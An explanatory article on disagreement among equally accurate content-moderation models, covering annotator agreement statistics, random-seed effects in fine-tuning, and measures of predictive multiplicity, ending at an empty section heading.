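# Do automated moderation models disagree on content that human annotators judge unanimously?

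## How moderation models learn from human labels, and why their disagreement matters

Content moderation means deciding which posts stay on a website or social network and which are removed. On large platforms, machine-learning models now do much of this work. Developers train and test these models on labels from annotators, people who mark posts as, for example, toxic or not toxic. Models that match these labels equally well on average can still disagree about the same post. Do they disagree even about posts that every annotator labelled the same way?

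Automated moderation models do disagree on content that human annotators judge unanimously. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) found that classifiers that differed only in a random number set before training disagreed on sentences that annotators had judged unanimously, though they disagreed more on sentences that annotators disputed. The rate of disagreement depends on which models are compared and how it is calculated. The same group of models conflicts on 34% of sentences if we count every sentence on which at least two models differ, but on 8% if we average the rate over pairs of models.

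Platforms use moderation models because of the number of posts they handle. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 1.14 billion posts from one mid-sized network, Bluesky, between March and December 2025. A moderation system has to decide whether to leave each post up or take it down, even though the underlying judgment is a matter of degree on which people may differ.

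### From annotators' votes to a verdict

Before a moderation model can score a comment, people have to label many others for it to learn from. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe this process for Wikipedia's discussion pages in *Ex Machina*. They asked crowd workers whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, removed workers who scored below 70% on test questions, and gathered at least ten judgements on each of 115,737 comments. They had tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement, so the number of unanimous comments in a dataset depends partly on the wording of the question.

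The rating question varies between datasets. For Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Yue (2026) used comments from this archive in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. About two thirds of them have four raters each, and those raters saw each comment without the one it replied to.

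The developers then merge the votes, usually by majority. Suppose seven of ten annotators call the invented comment an attack. It gets the label "attack", the same as a comment that all ten condemned, so the training data no longer distinguish the two. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried keeping the split, so that a seven-to-three comment carried the label 0.7. In all four model designs they tested, training on these fractions gave better predictions, even of the majority verdict. Annotators were not unanimous on most of their comments, so majority voting discards a good deal of information about disagreement. A single vote can also decide the label. Yue counts a comment as toxic when at least half its raters call it toxic, so a two-two tie is labelled toxic, but the label reverses if one of the two raters who called it toxic changes their vote.

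The next step is usually fine-tuning, in which developers make a moderation classifier by taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it briefly on the labelled posts. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) describe the usual recipe for BERT, an older Google model with 340 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They kept the existing weights as a starting point and added a small final layer of 2,048 new ones, which converts the model's internal representation of a text into a verdict. Training then went through the labelled examples three times in batches of sixteen, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the labels.

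Given a new comment, the classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the meaning of that score depends on the training labels. If the classifier was trained on majority votes, the score estimates the probability that most annotators would call the comment an attack, as Wulczyn and colleagues point out. If it was trained on the fraction of annotators who called each comment an attack, the score estimates that fraction for the new comment.

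A platform has to set a threshold score above which it acts on a comment. For years many publishers got their scores from Perspective API, a free Google service. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a documentation page for comment software built on that service, gives a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores above the threshold, the software warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a human moderator. A hypothetical comment scoring 0.76 would be published immediately, even though seven in ten annotators would call it an attack.

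There is no neutral place to put the threshold. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, writes the choice as a comparison of costs. If *p* is the probability that a comment is toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed toxic comment, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrongful removal. Removal is the cheaper option once

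*p* > cost of wrongful removal / (cost of wrongful removal + cost of a miss).

A threshold of 0.8 therefore fits a platform that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss. The formula assumes that scores behave like probabilities, but often they don't. When Yadav tested a cheap commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, an average of only 49% of raters had labeled the comments it scored at 0.97 as toxic.

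Developers judge the trained model by its test accuracy. Before training, they set aside some labelled posts (a fifth of them in the Wikipedia study), and afterwards they count how often the model's classification of those posts matches the merged label. But when annotators split six to four, the model can be marked wrong for choosing the same label as four of them. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when toxic posts are rare. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments were attacks, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.1% of the time.

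### What the random seed changes

Fine-tuning involves chance because the software randomly sets the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the training posts. It generates these choices from a number called the random seed, and repeats them if given the same seed. The choice of seed is arbitrary, but changing it produces a different model from the same posts, labels and settings.

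Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, varying only the random seeds. Starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the spread in results. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points on a film-review task with 67,000 training examples. On a reasoning task with 2,500 examples, it was about 7 points, partly because some runs failed outright. A fair comparison of reseeded models has to exclude failed runs, or it will count their errors as disagreement between equally good models.

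*Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports experiments in which toxic-text classifiers were retrained with different random seeds. One large model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on non-toxic posts) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 on a hate-speech dataset, while a measure of how unequally its errors fell on different groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. The retrained versions were about equally accurate but evidently misclassified different posts.

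A second seed might give the invented comment a score of 0.83 instead of 0.76. The change is small, but the comment no longer appears immediately. Its author gets a warning, and a rewrite that still scores above 0.8 goes to the moderators' queue. Some conflicts between models are like this, with similar scores on either side of a threshold, and a count of verdicts doesn't distinguish them from conflicts where the scores are far apart.

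### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Yue expects large language models to take over toxicity measurement. The operator writes a question or a policy into the prompt, adds the post, and uses the model's answer as the verdict. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, this method doesn't require training on labelled posts, but the operator still needs human labels to check whether the answers are good.

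Prompted models get much of their guidance from the wording of the prompt, while trained models get it from labels. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models different amounts of Bluesky's moderation policy, which runs to about 3,000 words. Given only the names and descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged many more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged. For the best model, using past moderation decisions as examples in the prompt instead worked about equally well.

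A fine-tuned classifier also learns from its labels how common toxicity is supposed to be, but a prompted model has no such labels to learn from. When Yue asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, the same question the Civil Comments raters had answered, it marked 22% of comments as toxic, compared with 7.6% by the raters' votes.

How two models differ affects what we can infer from their disagreement. Two classifiers trained on the same data and labels but with different random seeds disagree only because of chance in training. Two language models from different companies differ in nearly everything, including how readily they flag content, so they may disagree because one is stricter overall. Two of the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested usually agreed when given identical policy text, but they still disagreed on some recurring kinds of post, with one often labelling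 as safe what the other labelled "rude".

### Two models, ten posts

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree often, as an invented example shows. Annotators labelled ten posts, unanimously in every case, and two models each classified all ten.

| Post | All annotators | Model A | Model B | Do the models agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | toxic | yes |
| 2 | toxic | toxic | toxic | yes |
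| 3 | toxic | not toxic | toxic | no |
| 4 | toxic | toxic | not toxic | no |
| 5 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | yes |
| 6 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | yes |
| 7 | not toxic | toxic | not toxic | no |
| 8 | not toxic | not toxic | toxic | no |
| 9 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | yes |
| 10 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | yes |

Model A is wrong on posts 3 and 7, and Model B on posts 4 and 8. Both are 80% accurate and each removes four posts, so a platform that tracked only accuracy and the number of removals would see no difference between them. Yet they disagree on four of the ten posts. For example, Model A removes post 7, which is harmless, while Model B keeps it.

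Two models that each make two errors can conflict on at most four posts. When the only possible answers are yes and no, exactly one model is wrong in each conflict, so every conflict accounts for one error. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove more generally that the share of conflicting predictions is at most twice the first model's error rate, plus any extra error allowed for the second. The minimum is zero, which happens when both models are wrong on the same posts, so accuracy limits how often two models can disagree but doesn't determine how often they do.

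Real models tend to disagree much less than their accuracy would allow. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained a model called RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on a range of language tasks, none of them moderation. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the five versions averaged 85% accuracy, with little variation between them. Two models with that accuracy could disagree on up to about 30% of the questions, but the average pair disagreed on only 5%. Both models were right on 82% and both were wrong on the remaining 12% or so, which means that they shared most of their errors. Disagreement reveals only the errors that one model makes and the other doesn't, so two models that agree may be making the same mistake.

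This matters largely because accuracy generally doesn't identify a single best model. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) observe in *Model Multiplicity* that developers who select on accuracy alone are left with many candidates they can't tell apart. They may then deploy one of them because of a choice they didn't notice making.

### Why unanimous cases are the telling ones

Suppose the annotators had split two against two on posts 3, 4, 7 and 8. The conflicts between the models would then seem fairly harmless. Whichever verdict a model gave, half the annotators would agree with it, and the official label would depend on who happened to be rating that day. Models that split only on posts like these might be reproducing disagreement that already existed among people. If anything could fix this, it would be a clearer policy, and retraining would not help much.

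When two models conflict on a clear item, meaning one that all its annotators labelled the same way, one of the models has departed from the annotators' label. The annotators didn't disagree about the item, so the models had no human doubt to learn from, and the ambiguity must come from the models and the way they were trained.

Human disagreement about other posts can still contribute to model disagreement on a post that humans judge unanimously. Suppose one comment containing the word "idiot" is labelled toxic in the training data on a six-to-four vote, and a similar one is labelled harmless on a four-to-six vote. The boundary that training draws between them is then poorly fixed, and a different random seed may move it far enough to change how the model classifies a third comment that no human reader would hesitate over. The uncertainty about that third comment is still in the model, since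 human readers agree on it.

A moderation model's uncertainty does not always track disagreement among human raters. Yadav compared the two for the cheap commercial model on 142,658 Civil Comments posts, a sample that deliberately included many contested ones, and found a correlation of −0.04, or essentially none. The uncertainty of Perspective and other specialist toxicity classifiers matched rater disagreement much better, so each model has to be checked separately.

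Clear items also matter in practice. A platform can send posts it knows are contentious to human reviewers, but the easy posts are the ones it most wants to automate, so the case for automation is weakest if models are unreliable on them. Model disagreement on a clear item is stronger evidence when more people labelled the item, because four annotators are far more likely than ten to agree by chance.

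## How human agreement is measured, and what a unanimous label proves

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is raw agreement, the share of posts to which they give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each flagged 4% of posts at random, without reading them, would agree on about 92% of posts, because both would leave nearly all of them unflagged.

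Researchers therefore usually report a coefficient that corrects for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, goes through the common ones, and most of them can take the same form:

coefficient = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate *P*ₑ.

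Cohen's kappa (*κ*) compares two annotators and uses each one's own flagging rate. If A flags a share *a* of the posts and B flags a share *b*, then *P*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators. For each post, it uses the share of annotator pairs that agree. If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, 24 of the 45 pairs agree, a share of 0.53. Kappa averages these shares over all posts and estimates chance agreement from how common each label is overall. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with missing labels, which suits crowdsourced data because each person labels only a few of the posts. It can also treat "slightly toxic" as closer to "moderately toxic" than to "extremely toxic".

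Gwet's AC1 keeps the general form but changes the chance term. With two labels, *P*ₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of posts flagged, averaged over the annotators. This term is at most 0.5 and approaches 0 when nearly all posts get the same label, whereas kappa's chance term approaches 1. The two coefficients therefore diverge most when one label is rare, as the toxic label usually is.

### The same table in two coefficients

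Suppose A and B label the same 100 posts.

| | B keeps | B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| A flags | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

They agree on 95 posts, so *P*ₒ = 0.95. The two coefficients come out as follows:

- Cohen's kappa: *P*ₑ = 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9324, so *κ* = (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.26.
- Gwet's AC1: *q* = 0.035 and *P*ₑ = 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 = 0.0676, so AC1 = (0.95 − 0.0676) / (1 − 0.0676) = 0.95.

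Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also come to 0.26. On the popular Landis and Koch scale, 0.26 counts as "fair" agreement and 0.95 as "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1 at all, since AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. A dataset with an AC1 of 0.8 may well have less agreement than one with a kappa of 0.5.

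Both figures are informative. A and B agreed that most posts were harmless, but of the six posts that either of them flagged, both flagged only one.

Critics of kappa regard low values like this as a paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials randomised individuals. The evaluators' observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. (AC1 can exceed the observed agreement here because the 84% appears to count only trials on which all three evaluators agreed, while AC1 also counts agreement between two.) Zec and colleagues recommend AC1 as a general rule.

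That seems like bad advice for content moderation, where we mostly want to know whether people agree about the rare toxic posts. Suppose A and B had both kept the one post that they both flagged. They would no longer agree that any post was toxic, and kappa would fall to −0.02, but raw agreement would still be 95% and AC1 would still be 0.95. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a paper on detecting seizures in newborns, also found that AC1 stopped reflecting the amount of disagreement once one class outnumbered the other by more than ten to one. Dataset builders could avoid this problem by publishing the counts, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they like.

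### How much people agree about toxicity

Published agreement figures for toxicity are mostly low, even when the annotation is careful. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three fluent speakers of each of six languages labelled Reddit comments and could see part of the surrounding conversation. Fleiss' kappa for whether a comment might be toxic ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. The comments came from threads in which a language model had found hate speech, so the sample left out many easy, harmless threads.

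Professional annotators don't necessarily agree much more than crowd workers. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 for the original crowd labels on Civil Comments. They then gave 50 comments to two pools of annotators who specialised in subjective data. The six annotators with at least five years' experience reached 0.27, and the four with one year's experience reached 0.40. The pools were too small to conclude that experience reduces agreement, but neither came close to a consensus.

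For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and they did not all agree on 85% of the 107,620 comments. This is not an estimate for ordinary posts, because two features of the survey push the number up. The scale had five steps, so one rating of "slightly toxic" and another of "moderately toxic" counted as disagreement. The researchers also deliberately oversampled comments with middling Perspective API scores, because a pilot had shown that people disagreed most about these.

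Nearly all the comments with unanimous ratings were rated "not at all toxic". About 53% of all comments had that median rating, and the five participants were unanimous on 28% of those, which is about 15% of the whole survey. The total share of unanimous comments, whatever their rating, was also about 15%.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites an older dataset of 24,000 tweets with a similar pattern. Reported agreement was 92%, but a majority of annotators called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and all annotators called only 1.3% hate speech. The posts that annotators agree on in data like this are mostly harmless, so it makes sense to report results separately for unanimously toxic and unanimously harmless posts.

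People can also agree on a label for different reasons. Kumar and colleagues asked participants what kind of toxicity they saw, such as a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity. When all five participants considered a comment toxic, they all chose the same set of categories only 0.4% of the time.

### Scoring a classifier against individual opinions

If people disagree this much, a classifier that matches the merged label must still contradict many of them. Gordon and colleagues tried to work out how many. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The best published model for the Civil Comments data had reached 0.95.

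The researchers first had to separate real differences of opinion from slips, where an annotator departs from their own usual answer. Annotators had labelled some comments twice, giving about 100,000 repeat labels. If an annotator slips with probability *p*, their two labels for the same comment conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *p* can be calculated from how often annotators contradict themselves. On comments with a vote of about six to four, they did so 29% of the time, which puts *p* at about 18%. Correcting for slips at that rate changes a six-to-four vote to roughly two to one.

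Gordon and colleagues then drew ten labels for each comment from these corrected votes and scored the classifier against each one, so a verdict that a third of people reject now counts as wrong a third of the time.

Under this scoring, even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's verdict reached only 0.73. It matched 49% of the individual "toxic" judgments, because the annotators who made the rest were outvoted. A real model that had scored 0.973 against merged labels fell to 0.726. The problem is much smaller for tasks with less contested answers. When the task was to identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses, always giving the majority's answer was still 99.7% accurate after the correction.

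Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) presented a ROC AUC of 0.73 as the most that a toxicity model could really achieve, but a second way of estimating annotators' slips gave 0.81. The estimate also assumes a classifier that only answers yes or no. ROC AUC rewards graded scores, so a model that predicted the fraction of people who object to each comment could score higher. Still, no system that has to keep or remove each comment can satisfy people who want opposite things.

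When every annotator gave an item the same label, the merged label matches each individual opinion, so the correction changes nothing and mistakes on that item still count as mistakes.

### How much a unanimous vote proves

Agreement coefficients describe whole datasets. For a single post, the dissent rate is more useful: the chance that a randomly chosen person would disagree with the most common verdict. The annotators are only a sample, and a small sample can be unanimous by chance.

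Suppose 30% of people would disagree with the majority verdict on a post. Three annotators chosen at random would all give the majority verdict 34% of the time (0.7³) and all give the minority verdict 3% of the time (0.3³). They would therefore be unanimous 37% of the time, and about one in fourteen of those unanimous labels would be the minority verdict.

We can also reason backwards from a unanimous vote. If the dissent rate is *d*, the chance of seeing no dissent among *n* annotators is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *d* gives a 95% upper bound on the dissent rate:

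*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With any higher dissent rate, a vote without dissent would have come up less than one time in twenty.

| Annotators, all agreeing | Upper bound on the dissent rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 46 | 6% |

If the bound is above 50%, we can't rule out that most people hold the opposite view. Ruling that out takes five unanimous annotators. For larger panels the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so getting it down to 1% would take about 300 unanimous annotators.

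Moderation datasets tend to have few annotators per item. ToxiREX had three per comment, and most Civil Comments posts had four. Gordon and colleagues point out that Civil Comments' creators collected extra labels for comments whose status was uncertain. As a result, the comments that look clearest often have the fewest labels.

The upper bound is a worst case for one post. For a dataset, we also want to know how many contentious posts get unanimous labels by chance. If 800 of 1,000 posts have a dissent rate of 2% and the other 200 have a dissent rate of 30%, three annotators would be unanimous on about 827 posts, 74 of which (9%) would be contentious. Ten annotators would be unanimous on about 659, including only six contentious ones. A model's errors on posts that three annotators judged unanimously may therefore be partly explained by the contentious posts among them.

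However, the larger the panel, the more likely it is that one annotator's mistake will make an item disputed, meaning that at least one label differs from the others. If each annotator has a 2% chance of dissenting on a post, which carelessness could easily cause, a panel of ten will fail to agree on 18% of such posts. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Unanimity among ten people is therefore a much stricter test than unanimity among three, and any comparison between people and models has to allow for the size of each panel.

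### How annotators can agree and be mistaken

These calculations treat the annotators as a random sample of the people whose opinion matters. If they aren't, collecting more votes from the same source won't help. James distinguishes reliability, meaning that annotators apply a scheme consistently, from validity, meaning that the scheme captures what it is supposed to. High agreement is evidence only of reliability.

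Recruiting annotators from a narrow pool can produce labels that are reliable but mistaken. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, after adjusting for other traits, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. Five annotators from neither group could easily agree that a comment is harmless when many of the people it is aimed at would disagree.

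I would not put too much weight on group identity. Dutta and colleagues found that agreement between LGBTQ annotators and a control group was 0.21, not far below the 0.27 and 0.24 within the two groups.

People differ nearly as much within these groups as between them, so a more varied pool of annotators would catch only some cases of mistaken unanimity.

Dialect is a clearer case of annotators erring in the same direction. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that targeted prompts reduce this bias without eliminating it. If every annotator misreads the same idiom, their unanimous label is wrong, and a model that gives a different label may be right.

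Missing context can have the same effect. The comment "Nice work, genius" looks friendly on its own but cruel under a news story about a fatal accident. Civil Comments annotators worked without such context, so they might all label the comment harmless.

Agreement can also come from the instructions. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, where annotators are asked for their own judgement, from prescriptive annotation, where they are asked to apply a written rule and set their own views aside. To show the difference, they split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

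| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Giving annotators a short definition made no real difference to their agreement, but detailed guidelines raised it from low to high on the same posts. The number of clear items in a dataset therefore depends heavily on the instructions its annotators received.

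A unanimous label suggests that people find the post hateful if annotators gave their own opinions, and that the guidelines cover the post if they followed guidelines. A rule to flag every post containing a listed slur would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would also flag victims quoting the abuse they had received. Stanford HAI reports a related concern, that annotators given precise definitions suppress their real views to give the "right" answer.

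### Whether disagreement is a defect

Some researchers think dataset builders should stop trying to remove disagreement between annotators, because it carries information about both the post and the people reading it. This view is known as perspectivism. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites work in which capturing disagreement improved models' performance, surfaced minority views and uncovered ambiguities in the task. Schouten and colleagues found some support for this view when they reviewed their English annotations. Many annotations that seemed to conflict over what a toxic comment implied turned out to be compatible or defensible readings.

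Perspectivists also argue that majority voting already determines whose opinion counts, without anyone having thought about it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how each annotator would label a new comment. The operator chooses the mix of people on a simulated jury, and their predicted votes decide the result. When 18 moderators of online communities picked their own juries, the results differed from the standard approach on 14% of comments.

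The usual reply is that a platform needs one rule. Röttger and colleagues note that social media companies moderate according to detailed policies, so they need training labels that follow them. People can also read a written policy and object to it. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) adds that a classifier with a yes-or-no output needs consistent training labels, and concludes that most existing hate-speech datasets should ideally have been prescriptive.

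These positions can be combined. A simulated jury still delivers one verdict per comment, and a company could survey opinion descriptively before writing a rule and labelling its training data prescriptively. Röttger and colleagues warn against choosing neither approach, as they say most dataset creators have done. Annotators then follow the instructions where these are clear and their own views where they aren't. When they agree about a post, they may share an opinion of it or a reading of the instructions, and the labels alone don't show which.

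## How disagreement between equally accurate models is measured

Research on disagreement between models began with a worry about explanations. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables to predict an outcome, and many of the resulting equations will usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Each leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people tell a court very different stories about the same incident.

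Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Two such solutions could still give the same verdict on every case for different reasons, which Black and colleagues call procedural multiplicity. Predictive multiplicity, a term Marx and colleagues introduced, means that equally accurate models give conflicting verdicts. They studied predictions that affect people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. In one well-known dataset of defendants, a classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of them. Hsu and Calmon (2022) later updated Breiman's network experiment and showed conflicting predictions in three classification tasks. *Systemizing Multiplicity*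 (2025), a review, found 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme.

### Which models count as competing

To measure predictive multiplicity, we first need a rule for which models are equally accurate. Gomez and colleagues start from a reference model, such as one that a platform already uses, and include every model of the same type whose error is not much higher:

Rashomon set = { *h* in *H* : Err(*h*) ≤ (1 + *ε*) × Err(*h*_ref) }

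Here *H* is the class of models (for example, RoBERTa with every possible set of weights), Err(*h*) is the share of posts that model *h* gets wrong, and *ε* is the margin. If the reference model is wrong on 20% of posts and *ε* is 0.05, a competing model can be wrong on up to 21%.

Marx and colleagues add the margin instead of multiplying by it, so the condition is Err(*h*) ≤ Err(*h*_ref) + *ε*. The same *ε* of 0.05 would then allow models that are wrong on up to 25% of posts, so a margin can't be interpreted without its formula. Both definitions use error on the training data, which is a poor guide for large networks because they can fit their training posts almost perfectly. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) applies the idea to fine-tuned language models and describes the effect in terms of a held-out test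 set.

Marx and colleagues argue for allowing a small margin in performance, because a model that does slightly worse on the available data may turn out to be the better one in use.

Researchers can't list all the RoBERTa models that meet the condition, so they sample them. They hold the training data, architecture and settings constant, fine-tune the model many times with a new random seed each time, and discard any result whose error falls outside the margin. Gomez and colleagues kept 35 of 40 models this way.

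Marx and colleagues warn that a sample of models can miss conflicts. They avoided this problem by using linear classifiers, which are simple enough to search exhaustively. For each person in the data, they found the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction, then checked whether its error was within the margin. This method would be almost useless for a large language model. Such a model is so flexible that its prediction on any single post could probably be reversed without changing the others, so nearly every post would count as a conflict. Retraining is a better test for moderation because it shows how predictions vary among models the developer could easily have ended up with.

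Retraining this way covers only one source of variation. Black and colleagues also list the choice of input features, training examples and model class, any of which can produce an equally accurate model with different predictions. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proposes dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, as a way to explore the set of equally accurate models with less computation.

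### Setting the margin with a confidence interval

There is no standard value for *ε*. Researchers often pick a round figure such as 1%, or report results for several values. Gomez and colleagues instead use a method by Paes and colleagues that sets *ε* based on the amount of test data. The method uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion such as an error rate. If a model gets 91 of 1,000 test items wrong, its observed error is 9.1%, but its true error could plausibly be as high as 11%.

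The method treats two models as equally accurate if the intervals around their error rates overlap. The cutoff is the error rate at which another model's interval would begin at the upper end of the reference model's interval. The method excludes any model with a higher error rate.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, applied this to classifiers of medical images. The reference was the best of 50 models that differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. These are three of their results for one architecture, at 95% confidence:

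| Test images | Error of the best model | Highest error that still counts as equal |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 9.6% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| 8,825 | 5.2% | 6.2% |

For the 1,000 images, *ε* is 0.04 in the additive formula and 0.44 in the multiplicative one. With only 156 images, a model that makes more than twice as many mistakes as the best one still counts as equally accurate.

The interval method is too generous, as Lockfisch and colleagues partly acknowledge. It ignores the fact that both models were tested on the same items. McNemar's test takes this into account by looking only at the items on which two models conflict and checking whether one is right significantly more often than the other. In one group of 50 models, the interval method excluded two, while McNemar's test found a significant difference on the test images between the best model and 43 of the other 49. The best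 model's score was probably partly luck, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, a loose margin includes models that are measurably worse, and their extra mistakes are then counted as disagreement between equally accurate models.

### Four ways to count conflicts

We can count the conflicts among competing models in several ways. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of posts, *h*(*x*) is model *h*'s verdict on post *x*, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

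Ambiguity, from Marx and colleagues, is the share of posts on which at least one competing model contradicts the reference model:

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σ 1[some *h* in the set has *h*(*x*) ≠ *h*_ref(*x*)]

Arbitrariness, from Gomez and colleagues, needs no reference. It is the share of posts on which any two competing models contradict each other:

arbitrariness = (1/*n*) Σ 1[some *h*₁, *h*₂ in the set have *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*)]

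If the reference is one of the models in the set, the two measures are equal, because whenever two models conflict, at least one of them also conflicts with the reference. If it is not, ambiguity can be higher, because the retrained models might all agree with each other but conflict with the platform's current model.

Pairwise disagreement starts from a single post. If *k* of *M* models flag it, the share of pairs that disagree is

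pairwise disagreement = 2*k*(*M* − *k*) / (*M*(*M* − 1))

and researchers usually average this over all posts. Self-consistency is the opposite, the share of pairs that agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2*k*(*M* − *k*) / (*M*(*M* − 1))

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different random resamples of the same training set make the same prediction about a case. Fleiss' kappa uses the same quantity for pairs of annotators, then corrects it for chance. To estimate self-consistency, the researchers trained a model on each of many resamples. In a dataset of defendants, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means the models split roughly 82 to 18 or more evenly on them. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so the models split almost evenly.

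Suppose five competing models each judge four posts.

| Post | Models that flag it | Do any two conflict? | Pairs that disagree | Pairwise disagreement | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | no | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | no | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | yes | 4 of 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 2 of 5 | yes | 6 of 10 | 60% | 40% |

The models disagree on two of the four posts, so arbitrariness is 50%. Mean pairwise disagreement is (0 + 0 + 40 + 60) / 4 = 25%, and mean self-consistency is 75%. If the platform uses a sixth model that flags none of these posts, ambiguity relative to that model is 75%, because post 2, which the other five all flag, also counts.

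Marx and colleagues also define discrepancy, the largest share of verdicts that could change if a platform replaced its model with one competitor. Discrepancy can be much lower than ambiguity. In their example, four classifiers each get a different quarter of 100 data points wrong. Any two of them conflict on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%, but every point gets a conflicting prediction from some model, so ambiguity is 100%. A platform that is about to switch models needs to know the discrepancy. Someone whose post was removed may care more about ambiguity, since it counts every post that could have received a different verdict.

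### What these figures leave out

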